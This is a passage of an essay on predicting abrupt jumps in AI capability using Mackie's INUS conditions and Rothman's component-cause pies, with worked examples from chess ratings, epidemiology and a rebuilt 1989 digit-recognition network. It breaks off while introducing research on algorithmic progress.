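# Conjunctive Causation and the Prediction of Abrupt Jumps in AI Capability

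## What counts as an abrupt jump in AI capability

Conjunctive causation occurs when several factors produce an effect only if all of them are present. A bank vault with two locks, for example, opens only when both keys have been turned. Some artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities may likewise appear only once a training method, enough data and enough computing power are all in place. AI forecasters often extend trend lines, but a chart of how far the vault door stood open would have stayed at zero until the second key turned. This raises the question of whether a trend line can predict a capability that depends on several factors at once.

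The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman each gave an account of joint causation that bears on predicting abrupt jumps in AI capability. Neither account concerns AI, and apparently nobody has yet published an application of either to such jumps, so what they imply about AI is inferred rather than established. Any such inference must specify what "jump" means, because people use the word for at least four different things, and a trend line gives better warning of some than of others.

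### The parts of an AI system

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input (a photograph, say, or half a sentence) into an output (a label, or the next word). Training sets those numbers. The program makes a guess about an example, and an automatic procedure measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats across an enormous number of examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

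Compute is the amount of calculation used in training or running a model, usually expressed as a count of arithmetic operations. Data are the examples a model trains on. Algorithms are the methods: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the order and type of training. In its announcement of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defines algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models from different years. A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach the maximum, so tracking a longer trend usually needs a composite such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

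### Measuring a discontinuity in years

The research group AI Impacts has studied abrupt progress across the history of technology. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level its past trend predicts. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

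AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with a hypothetical case. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century's worth of expected progress that arrives at once after a century of no progress does not count as a discontinuity, since the measure has only caught up with its trend.

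AI Impacts uses chess as an illustration. The Swedish Chess Computer Association used to play programs against one another on standard hardware and rate them in Elo points, a measure of playing strength also used for human players. AI Impacts first described a discontinuity in this record in 2007, worth a little over five years of progress at previous rates. Its later recount, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump in 2008 and its size at four years. The year-end ratings suggest how both sizes could be right. The best program's rating rose from 1631 points at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 the best program had 3238 points. That one-year gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 4.3 years after subtracting the year that passed.

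According to the recount, the chess jump came when the Swedish list added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, and moved some programs to faster computers at the same time. The average program on the list gained about 120 points. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large jump when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. So the faster hardware helped other programs, and Deep Rybka 3 did well without it. The two causes coincided and their effects added up, unlike the keys to the vault, each of which is useless alone. A jump with two causes is therefore not enough to show that a capability needs both.

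The method's weak point is the choice of past trend. AI Impacts treats a series as a straight line or an exponential curve unless it is very clearly something else, uses the average rate between two data points instead of a fitted line, and generally accepts a new, faster trend only at the third point. These choices are reasonable, but others would give different results. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships from 1637 to 1876. On a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards the vertical, there are none. The SS *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from any plausible continuation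 of the trend, and it counts only ten robust jumps of a century or more.

Its lower cut-off for a "moderate" discontinuity is ten years of progress, so the chess jump does not qualify. That cut-off is sensible for ships and bridges but far too high to be useful for AI in 2026, because a gain of even a few months' progress can matter to somebody deciding whether to release a model.

### Four meanings of "jump"

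AI Impacts measures abrupt jumps as breaks in a trend over calendar time. A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the scores of its successive models had risen in nearly a straight line, at about 15.7 points a year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the announcement, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, from two months earlier. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken about six months, so AI Impacts' method would count it as a discontinuity of about four months. The larger figure in the essay's title is the two months multiplied by 4.28, Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up. The essay acknowledges that its reading of the chart may be off.

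A lasting change in the growth rate changes the slope of the line on a chart, but no single model has to be far better than its predecessor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. After one year at the new rate, a forecast based on the old slope would be six years behind, even without a jump between one model and the next. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so an ability that comes from that stage can appear without affecting the loss curve.

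A single new data point cannot show whether capability made a one-off jump or began growing faster. In Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview, growth sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The next model, Opus 4.7, fell on the old trend line, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not move the frontier. Better evidence came in November from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies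 are included. This favours faster growth over a one-off jump, but the low end of the range is close to no change.

Researchers also speak of a jump when an ability appears suddenly as a model is trained or enlarged. These jumps are measured against training steps or model size, not years. For example, a small network might get nearly every sum wrong for most of its training and then, within a short stretch, get nearly every sum right. Researchers dispute how far such cases in language models are real and how far the scoring rule creates them. Neither training steps nor model size translates directly into dates. If a developer makes each model ten times larger than the last, an ability that grows smoothly with size can still jump from one release to the next. Conversely, a very sharp rise during a single training run does not affect the yearly trend if last year's model had the same ability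 by the end of its own training.

Finally, smooth technical progress can have a sudden practical effect. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold and gives the example of boats, which may improve a little every year but at some point become able to reach the next island. Computer chess crossed such a threshold in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. The best rating on the Swedish list rose by 81 points in 1997, a good year's gain but not an abrupt jump. The break in the trend came in 2008, when machines had long been beating champions.

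AI Impacts doubts that payoff thresholds often bring a sudden gain in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, and bullet speed would jump without a matching jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument that has had little testing, though nuclear weapons fit it, since explosive power per unit of weight leapt in 1945 and cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so. Because the argument is only about value for money, it is little reassurance to someone worried about what a model can do at any price.

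Fast progress differs from an abrupt jump because people can extrapolate a smooth curve, even a steep one. It may still leave them as little time to react as a jump does.

### One series, several verdicts

The choice of measure can create a jump or remove one. The table below shows invented yearly results for one family of models on one benchmark, expressed in four ways. The logarithm is base 10, and a model passes if its error rate is below 10%.

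| Year | Error rate | Logarithm of error rate (%) | Questions per mistake | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.60 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 32% | 1.51 | 3.1 | No |
| 3 | 24% | 1.38 | 4.2 | No |
| 4 | 16% | 1.20 | 6.3 | No |
| 5 | 8% | 0.90 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 1% | 0.00 | 100 | Yes |

The error rate falls by eight points a year and then by seven, so it contains no jump. Its logarithm falls by an average of 0.17 a year up to year 5 and by 0.90 in year 6, which is about 5.2 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of roughly four years. If performance is measured as questions per mistake and the past trend is assumed to be linear, year 6 is 34 years ahead of the trend. If performance is measured against the pass mark, the whole change happens in year 5, when the error rate fell by only its usual amount.

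All four columns are accurate, and which one matters depends on the use. For someone who asks single questions, the fall in the error rate from 8% to 1% is a modest improvement. For a task of fifty steps that must all be done correctly, the chance of success rises from under 2% in year 5 to about 61% in year 6, assuming that mistakes are independent. It is therefore sensible to try several forms of a measure before announcing a jump. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them, although it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

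### Tests, thresholds and the time between them

AI Impacts is interested in discontinuities because of their possible consequences, such as one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others. Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, have a more routine reason for interest. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The frameworks also specify when the developer will test for these capabilities. A reassuring result therefore applies only to the date of the test, but people rely on it until the next test.

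Let *s* be a model's score today, *g* the trend's yearly growth, *t* the years until the next test and *T* the score at which a capability becomes dangerous. Roughly, if progress stays on trend, the developer is safe until the next test as long as *s* + *gt* < *T*. If a discontinuity worth *j* years of trend progress may occur before then, the condition becomes *s* + *g*(*t* + *j*) < *T*. The Mythos Preview figures illustrate the difference, with an imaginary danger threshold of 160. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and the trend rose 15.7 points a year, which implied a score of 158 after four months, so testing every four months would have looked adequate. A discontinuity worth four months of progress raises that score to 163. Mythos Preview scored about 161, above the threshold, after two months.

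None of these quantities is currently easy to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that even *s* has become harder to establish. The delay between observing and reporting has also begun to matter. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July, and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold by then.

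The hardest term to estimate is *j*. Past scores can be used to estimate *g*, but they can be used to estimate *j* only to the extent that the next jump resembles earlier ones. When a capability lacks just one of the several factors it needs, the record of past scores may contain no earlier jump.

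## Causes that work only together: INUS conditions and component causes

Calling a factor "missing" implies that the factors already present are not enough to produce the capability, and that adding the absent one would make them enough. Mackie gave such causal claims an exact logical form, and Rothman turned a very similar idea into a practical tool for studying disease.

### The short circuit and the fire

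Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The experts know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if a good sprinkler had been in the right place. Mackie takes them to mean that the short circuit was part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions in the set would not have been sufficient without it.

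He called such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. The short circuit is insufficient by itself, but the remaining conditions would not have started the fire without it. The set is unnecessary because fires start in other ways, and sufficient because a fire follows whenever all of it is present. Mackie conceded that "necessary" is slightly too strong, because something else might have taken the short circuit's place, and later writers usually read the N as "non-redundant".

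In symbols, let A stand for the short circuit, B for inflammable material and C for a well-placed sprinkler. The combination "A and B and not-C" is a minimal sufficient condition, meaning that it is enough for the fire and has no part to spare. (An absence, here the lack of a sprinkler, can belong to the set.) Other minimal sufficient conditions describe fires that start with stoves or lightning. Now write X for everything that has to accompany A, and Y for all the other minimal sufficient conditions, joined by "or". Mackie's definition is then:

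*A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone.*

If A appears in every one of the alternative sets, it is necessary for the effect and still an INUS condition. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets yellow fever without it, but immune people do not get the disease even with it. He suggests that this necessity is why people call the virus *the* cause of yellow fever, but say only that eating sweets causes tooth decay. If only one set exists, so that there is no Y, Mackie calls A "at least" an INUS condition. Each key to the bank vault has this status if the door opens in no other way, and is an INUS condition in the strict sense if a drill would also open it.

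In AI, each minimal sufficient condition would be a route to a capability. If every route requires a large amount of compute, the capability cannot arise without it, but having that much compute does not guarantee the capability.

People can know that A is an INUS condition without being able to list X or Y. Most people know that sweets rot teeth, but few can say exactly which other conditions must hold. Mackie calls such knowledge "gappy" and thinks most ordinary causal knowledge is like this. It is enough to explain a decayed tooth but not to predict an AI capability, because a forecaster who knows only that compute is one of the causes cannot tell whether the others are already in place.

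### The background held fixed

A causal claim also depends on what the speaker takes for granted, which Mackie calls the causal field. Someone who asks what causes influenza may want to know why some people catch it and others do not, and the virus is then a good answer. If the question is only about people who have been exposed to the virus, the virus cannot explain why some of them fell ill, because all of them were exposed. Mackie says the person asking can largely choose whether to treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field, but it cannot be both at once.

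The same would hold for AI. Compute is a possible answer to why a language model of 2026 can do something that no model of 2020 could. But compute cannot explain why one laboratory's model can do it and a rival's cannot if both used the same amount. In that comparison, compute is part of the causal field. Two people can disagree about "the" cause of a capability simply because they have different comparisons in mind.

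Comparisons are also the evidence for causal claims. Mackie imagines two otherwise similar cases, with the effect occurring in only one. If the effect has some necessary and sufficient condition, at least one of the differences between the cases is at least an INUS condition. When the cases differ in several ways, the comparison shows only that a cause lies somewhere among the differences. For example, people may discover that wine makes them drunk before they discover that the alcohol in it does. The comparison also doesn't show that features common to both cases are irrelevant. A new AI model usually differs from the last in size, data and training method at once, so comparing the two shows only that a cause lies somewhere among those changes.

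### Rothman's pies

Rothman published his model in 1976. He counted as a cause anything that, alone or with other causes, starts or permits a sequence of events leading to the effect (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, *Educational note*, 2020). Rothman and Greenland explain the model with pie diagrams in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005). A whole pie represents a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease, and each slice represents a component cause. The disease begins when the last slice is in place.

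Component causes need not occur at the same time. In Rothman and Greenland's example, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are components of the same sufficient cause, along with the person's shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail.

A disease can have several pies, and the same slice can appear in more than one. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* gives an example with five pies, which in Mackie's notation would be "(E and U1) or (U2 and U3) or (U1 and U4) or U5 or (not-E and U6)". U1 is in two of these pies, and U5 is a whole pie by itself. The exposure E completes a pie for people who have U1, but it protects people whose only other factor is U6, because they fall ill only without it.

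*Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the pie model to Mackie's definition, and the two accounts match closely:

| Mackie | Rothman | The vault |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient condition | Sufficient cause (a whole pie) | Both keys turned |
| A, at least an INUS condition | Component cause (a slice) | One key |
| X, what has to accompany A | The other slices of that pie | The other key |
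| Y, the alternatives | The other pies | A drill |
| A factor in every alternative | A slice found in every pie | Somebody at the vault door |

Mackie's version makes the background explicit and gives a rule for inferring a cause from a comparison. Rothman's version adds populations in which different people have different component causes, which makes it possible to count cases. It also handles time better, because Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause includes anything without which the disease would have begun later. This suits AI capabilities, where the practical question is often when something will become possible and seldom whether it will.

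Neither version makes it easy to discover which component causes make up a pie. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that several mechanisms are often compatible with the same effect in one person, and concludes that the model is more useful for thinking about causes than for inferring them from data.

### Who or what gets the credit

Rothman and Greenland note that turning on a light takes a power supply, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as a flipped switch. The switch seems to be the cause because it is usually the last component to be put in place. If the bulb had burned out and somebody replaced it with the switch already on, the bulb would seem to be the cause, although the set of causes would be the same. Mackie likewise calls it arbitrary to rank the non-redundant parts of one sufficient condition as "main" and "secondary".

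If an AI capability depends on a method, data and compute together, observers will tend to credit whichever arrives last. That factor explains why the capability appeared when it did, but adding more of it elsewhere will not produce the capability without the other two.

How strong a cause appears also depends on how common its partners are. Suppose an effect occurs in anyone who has both A and B, and in anyone for whom some other route is complete. Let *b* be the proportion of people who have B and *y* the proportion for whom the other route is complete, and assume the two are independent. If nobody has A, the effect occurs in a proportion *y*. If everybody has A, it occurs in *y* + *b*(1 − *y*). The measured effect of A is therefore *b*(1 − *y*), which varies with *b* and *y* even though A works in the same way throughout. With no other route, it is 1 percentage point when 1% of people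 have B and 90 points when 90% do. If another route is complete for half the population, the 90 points fall to 45.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see yellow shanks in only one and call the trait genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will blame the diet. In Mackie's terms, the corn is part of the first farmer's causal field and the genes are part of the second's. By the same reasoning, a training method that works only in large models would look almost worthless in tests on small ones, and the same method could later look very powerful.

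The third consequence concerns shares of credit. Pearce and Greenland (2022) give illustrative figures for lung cancer, in cases per 1,000 people over ten years:

| | Asbestos | No asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 35 | 10 |
| Non-smokers | 5 | 1 |

Of the 35 cases among people with both exposures, one would have occurred anyway. Smoking alone accounts for nine (10 − 1), and asbestos alone for four (5 − 1). The remaining 21 required both. If these people had never smoked, 30 of the 35 cases (86%) would not have occurred, including the 21 that required both exposures. Removing asbestos instead would have prevented 25 cases, or 71% (the paper prints 61%, an arithmetic slip). The two shares add up to 157%.

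The totals are consistent because each includes the same 21 joint cases. Removing both exposures would prevent 30 + 25 − 21 = 34 cases, leaving one background case. The interaction contrast, which is the joint effect of two factors minus the sum of their separate effects, is also 34 − (9 + 4) = 21. Interpreting that number as a count of joint cases requires assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone or blocks the other's effect. Statistical tests for joint action rest on similar assumptions.

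The shares of an effect due to each of its causes can add up to any amount over 100%. A lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source has "500% causality", according to *The causal pie model*, because removing any one of the five puts out the light. In the 1970s, according to Rothman and Greenland, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health claimed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left over. The claim may have been too high, but their argument didn't show that, because one case of cancer can be due to both smoking and exposures at work.

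Debates about whether compute or better algorithms produced an advance in AI can make the same mistake. If removing a model's large computing budget would make it fail at 70% of the tasks it can now do, removing its algorithms could still make it fail at up to 100% of them. Dividing the credit into shares that total 100% makes sense where contributions simply add, as those of the new program and the faster hardware roughly did in the chess ratings of 2008.

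### Back-up causes

Suppose Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their gang would have sent other members if they had not. Philosophers call this kind of case pre-emption. On a simple test of causation, something is a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. The crime would have occurred without Smith and Jones, so the test gives the absurd result that they did not cause it.

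In 1965 Mackie held that Smith and Jones were the cause of the crime, because their actions and the surrounding conditions together made up a complete sufficient condition for it. The back-up plan belonged to a different sufficient condition, which was never complete because it required that Smith and Jones *not* act. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) writes that by 1974 Mackie had changed his mind and denied that such a pair caused the crime. Strevens thinks Mackie gave up his earlier view too soon.

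Strevens imagines a prince who breaks a jar by throwing a cannonball at it, while his grandmother stands ready to throw another if he fails. The prince's throw, the jar's position, a clear path between them and the laws of physics are together sufficient for the jar to break. Without the throw, the other conditions would not be sufficient, so the throw is a cause. This set of conditions does not need to include the grandmother. If she also throws, a moment after him, her throw is not a cause. Every condition in a set must be true, and a sufficient set that included her throw would also need the jar to be still standing when her ball arrived, which is false.

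In a harder case, the grandmother has resolved to smash the jar in ten minutes if it is still whole, but the prince breaks it before then. She never misses, so her resolve guarantees a broken jar and seems to qualify as a cause. Strevens excludes it by defining "sufficient" more strictly. Each step in the reasoning from the conditions to the effect must correspond to a real causal process, and no such process led from her resolve to the breakage. This solves the problem, but applying the definition then requires already knowing something about what influences what.

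Suppose one laboratory reaches a capability with a new training method a month before a rival would have reached it with more data. The method caused the capability, but banning the method would have delayed the capability by only a month. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes the question "why does it happen?", which the pie model addresses, from "what if?", which requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. We can explain how the capability arose without considering the rival laboratory, but we have to consider the rival to forecast when the capability will first appear or to plan how to prevent it.

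### Causes that are only symptoms

A more serious objection concerns two effects of one cause. At five o'clock, factory hooters sound in Manchester and workers in London go home. The Manchester hooters do not send the Londoners home. But suppose the hooters have sounded, nothing except the time could have set them off, and London's own arrangements for stopping work at five are working. Then it must be five o'clock, and the Londoners will stop work. The hooters are a non-redundant part of this sufficient condition, so they pass Mackie's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) works through the example. Mackie himself recognised the problem in 1974 and thought his theory was at best incomplete.

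Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, argues that the fault arises because Mackie removed only some of the redundancy. Mackie required each sufficient condition to have no redundant parts, but he did not require the list of alternative conditions to have no redundant members. Suppose C causes both A and B, D is another cause of A, and E is another cause of B. The list of sufficient conditions for B is then "(A and not-D) or C or E". The list includes "A and not-D" because A must have had a cause, and if that cause was not D, it was C, which also produces B.

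But the list does not need this entry, because whenever B occurs, either C or E has occurred. It does need both C and E. Without C, it would miss cases in which C produces B while D is also present, and without E, it would miss cases in which E acts alone. The stricter definition, which Baumgartner develops from work by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, therefore requires a minimally necessary list of minimally sufficient conditions. A factor is a direct cause of B only if it appears in such a list and stays there no matter how many further factors investigators add.

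That last requirement matters in practice because investigators who had not discovered C would have no reason to remove "A and not-D", and would mistake A for a cause. In AI, a bigger computing budget might improve both a model's chess and its programming. Someone who overlooked the budget could conclude that skill at chess helps to produce skill at programming. Chess might still be a useful warning sign as long as the budget affected both, but keeping the model bad at chess would not keep it bad at programming.

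Philosophers still debate the stricter definition. Baumgartner and Falk, in *Boolean Difference-Making*, also require that no whole cause-and-effect statement in a larger model be redundant. De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, gives a case in which their theory cannot pick out a single causal structure, and argues for another non-redundancy condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in January 2026, also reports that such theories can define causation in wholly non-causal terms or apply to the standard examples, but not both.

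These difficulties matter less for forecasting than for philosophy. The philosophers want to derive causation from patterns of presence and absence alone, but someone studying an AI model also knows a good deal about how its training works, and can follow Strevens and use that knowledge to discard false causes.

### When factors come in degrees

The main difficulty in applying both accounts to AI is that, in their basic form, they treat a factor as either present or absent, but compute and data come in amounts, and every developer has some of both. Rothman and Greenland meet the same problem with tobacco. "Compute" is as imprecise as "smoking," which they say is too imprecise to be a component cause until somebody specifies the type of smoke, how often and how deeply the person inhales, and for how long.

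Many causes vary in size, and for these Mackie replaced necessary and sufficient conditions with functional dependence, in which the size of the effect depends on the sizes of a complete set of factors and each factor is a partial cause. He regarded presence and absence as a limiting case. But functional dependence alone does not show that factors work only together. A score equal to A plus B depends on both factors, as does a score equal to A times B, but only the product stays at zero when either factor is zero.

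Another solution is to turn an amount into a yes-or-no condition by specifying a range or a minimum. In Strevens's example, a 2 kg cannonball breaks a jar, but any ball between, say, 1 and 10 kg would have broken it and still been light enough to throw. The cause is therefore that the ball's weight lay within that range. By analogy, the component cause of an AI capability would be using at least *c* operations of compute, where *c* is the smallest number that is enough when the other factors are in place.

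But *c* changes with those other factors. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁵ operations with an old training method but only 10²⁴ with a new one. These are two routes to the capability, and a developer with the old method and 3 × 10²⁴ operations has completed neither. It needs more compute to complete the old route, but only the new method to complete the new one, because it already has more than enough compute for that. If methods improve by many small steps, there are as many routes as steps, and a curve showing how much compute each method needs is more useful than a collection of pies.

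An analysis must also specify the level of the effect, because that choice can determine whether two causes count as joint. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test. A better method adds 20 points, more compute adds 20, and the two together add 40, so the interaction contrast for the score is zero. If the pass mark is 70, the model passes only with both improvements, so they appear to be joint causes of passing. If the pass mark is 55, either improvement is enough, so they are alternative causes. Evaluators therefore need an independent reason for the pass mark they choose, such as evidence of the score at which an ability becomes dangerous.

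## Whether compute, data and algorithms are complements or substitutes

Compute, data and better algorithms all improve AI models, but factors can all help without belonging to the same sufficient cause. For example, two taps help to fill a bath, but either could fill it alone. To find out whether either of two factors is enough alone or both are needed, an investigator needs results with neither factor, with each one alone and with both.

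### A test for joint action

Let p11 be the probability of the effect when both factors are present, p10 and p01 the probabilities when only the first or only the second is present, and p00 the probability when both are absent. In these terms, the interaction contrast is:

*p11 − p10 − p01 + p00*

If it is positive, the factors are complements, and each is worth more when the other is plentiful. If it is negative, they are substitutes. Neither sign proves that anything needs both factors. For that, VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived stricter tests. Joint action must exist if:

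*p11 − p10 − p01 > 0*

"Joint action" here means that some individuals show the effect when both factors are present, but not when only one is. If there were no such individuals, everyone who showed the effect with both factors would also show it with at least one of them alone, so p11 could not exceed p10 + p01.

Adding p00 back restores the interaction contrast and makes the test easier to pass, but the test is then valid only if neither factor ever prevents the effect. Suppose everybody is born with a disease. A drug cures it, but a certain food stops the drug from working. With the food as the first factor and the drug as the second, p00, p10 and p11 are all 1 and p01 is 0. The interaction contrast is 1, although nobody needs both the food and the drug to be ill. The strict test correctly gives 0.

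*Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease* (VanderWeele, 2012) applied the tests to data from Ecuador. Compared with people who had neither infection, diarrhoea was 2.63 times as likely in people with rotavirus alone, 1.13 times with the parasite *Giardia* alone, and 10.72 times with both. The strict test gives 10.72 − 2.63 − 1.13 = 6.96, so some people must fall ill only when they have both infections. For *Giardia* and a group of gut bacteria, the same calculation gives 0.25, with a margin of error wide enough that there may be no interaction.

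Failing the test does not rule out joint action. Suppose that, of 100 programming tasks, 20 require both a larger model and a better training method, 40 require either one, and the rest are too hard even with both. A model with one improvement solves 40 tasks and a model with both solves 60. The test gives 60 − 40 − 40 = −20, even though 20 tasks need both. As long as neither factor does harm, the interaction contrast is the number of cases that need both minus the number that either would produce, so it is positive only when the first number is larger.

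VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, extend the test to any number of factors. For compute, data and algorithms, the test would subtract the three probabilities of success with exactly one factor missing from the probability of success with all three. They assume that nothing else differs systematically between the groups, that each individual has a definite outcome under each combination, and that one individual's outcome does not depend on which factors the others receive.

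AI models can violate all of these assumptions. Developers tend to use their newest methods in their largest training runs, so a comparison of released models mixes the effects of the two. Training also involves chance, and some models learn from the output of others. A method that helps some networks may also harm others. Adam, a popular procedure for adjusting a network's numbers, helps the networks behind today's language models, but the best versions of an older design mostly used a different procedure. Controlled experiments are therefore much better evidence than a list of models and their scores.

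### A digit reader from 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran something close to such an experiment. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. The original images had apparently been lost, so Karpathy took similar ones from a larger collection, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The 1989 network made 102 errors on its original test images, and Karpathy's copy made 82 on the new ones.

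He then added methods from the following 33 years. A modern way of scoring the network's guesses during training removed every error on the training images but raised the test errors to 87. Replacing the training procedure with a version of Adam brought them down to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, cut the errors to 43. Finally, he randomly switched off part of the network during training, a technique called dropout, and simplified how its units respond to their inputs. That left 32 errors. Separately, he trained the old network on 50,000 images, about seven times as many, and then combined the larger dataset with the modern methods. The test errors were:

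| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Modern methods alone avoided 50 errors, more data alone avoided 28, and the two together avoided 58. The interaction contrast is 58 − 50 − 28 = −20, so the two factors acted as substitutes. If neither improvement ever turned a right answer into a wrong one, either one alone was enough to correct the errors on 20 to 28 test images, and at most eight images needed both.

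The likely reason is that the two improvements addressed the same problem. The network was memorising its training images instead of learning what digits look like in general. More images reduce that problem, but so do shifted copies of the old images and dropout. Those last two steps prevented 40 of the 50 errors that modern methods avoided.

A forecaster could also assume that each improvement removes a fixed proportion of the errors. Modern methods alone left 32 of the 82 errors and more data alone left 54, so multiplying the two proportions predicts about 21 errors with both. The actual number was 24, which is close enough that the difference may be due to chance. The factors therefore look like clear substitutes when improvements are measured by the number of errors removed, but nearly independent when they are measured by the proportion removed.

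As in the earlier example of a pass mark, the answer also depends on the target:

| Target | What meets it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 errors | Any version, even without improvements |
| Fewer than 60 | Either improvement |
| Fewer than 40 | Modern methods, with or without more data |
| Fewer than 30 | Only both improvements together |
| Fewer than 20 | None of the four versions |

Reaching fewer than 30 errors requires both modern methods and more data, so they are component causes of one sufficient cause. Either is enough to reach fewer than 60. Factors that are substitutes on average can therefore form a conjunction if the target is demanding enough.

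The experiment is small and imperfectly controlled. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs differed in length. The baseline went through its images 23 times, the version with modern methods 80 times and the old network with more data 100 times. That last run processed about 30 times as many images as the baseline, so its improvement is partly due to more compute, though Karpathy found that longer training on the original images helped little. His network also had fewer than 10,000 parameters, and he pointed out that many later inventions only matter in much larger networks.

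### Algorithms whose value grows with compute

If some inventions matter only in large networks, compute and algorithms should be complements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for language models. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. (The figures here are from their revised version of 2026.)

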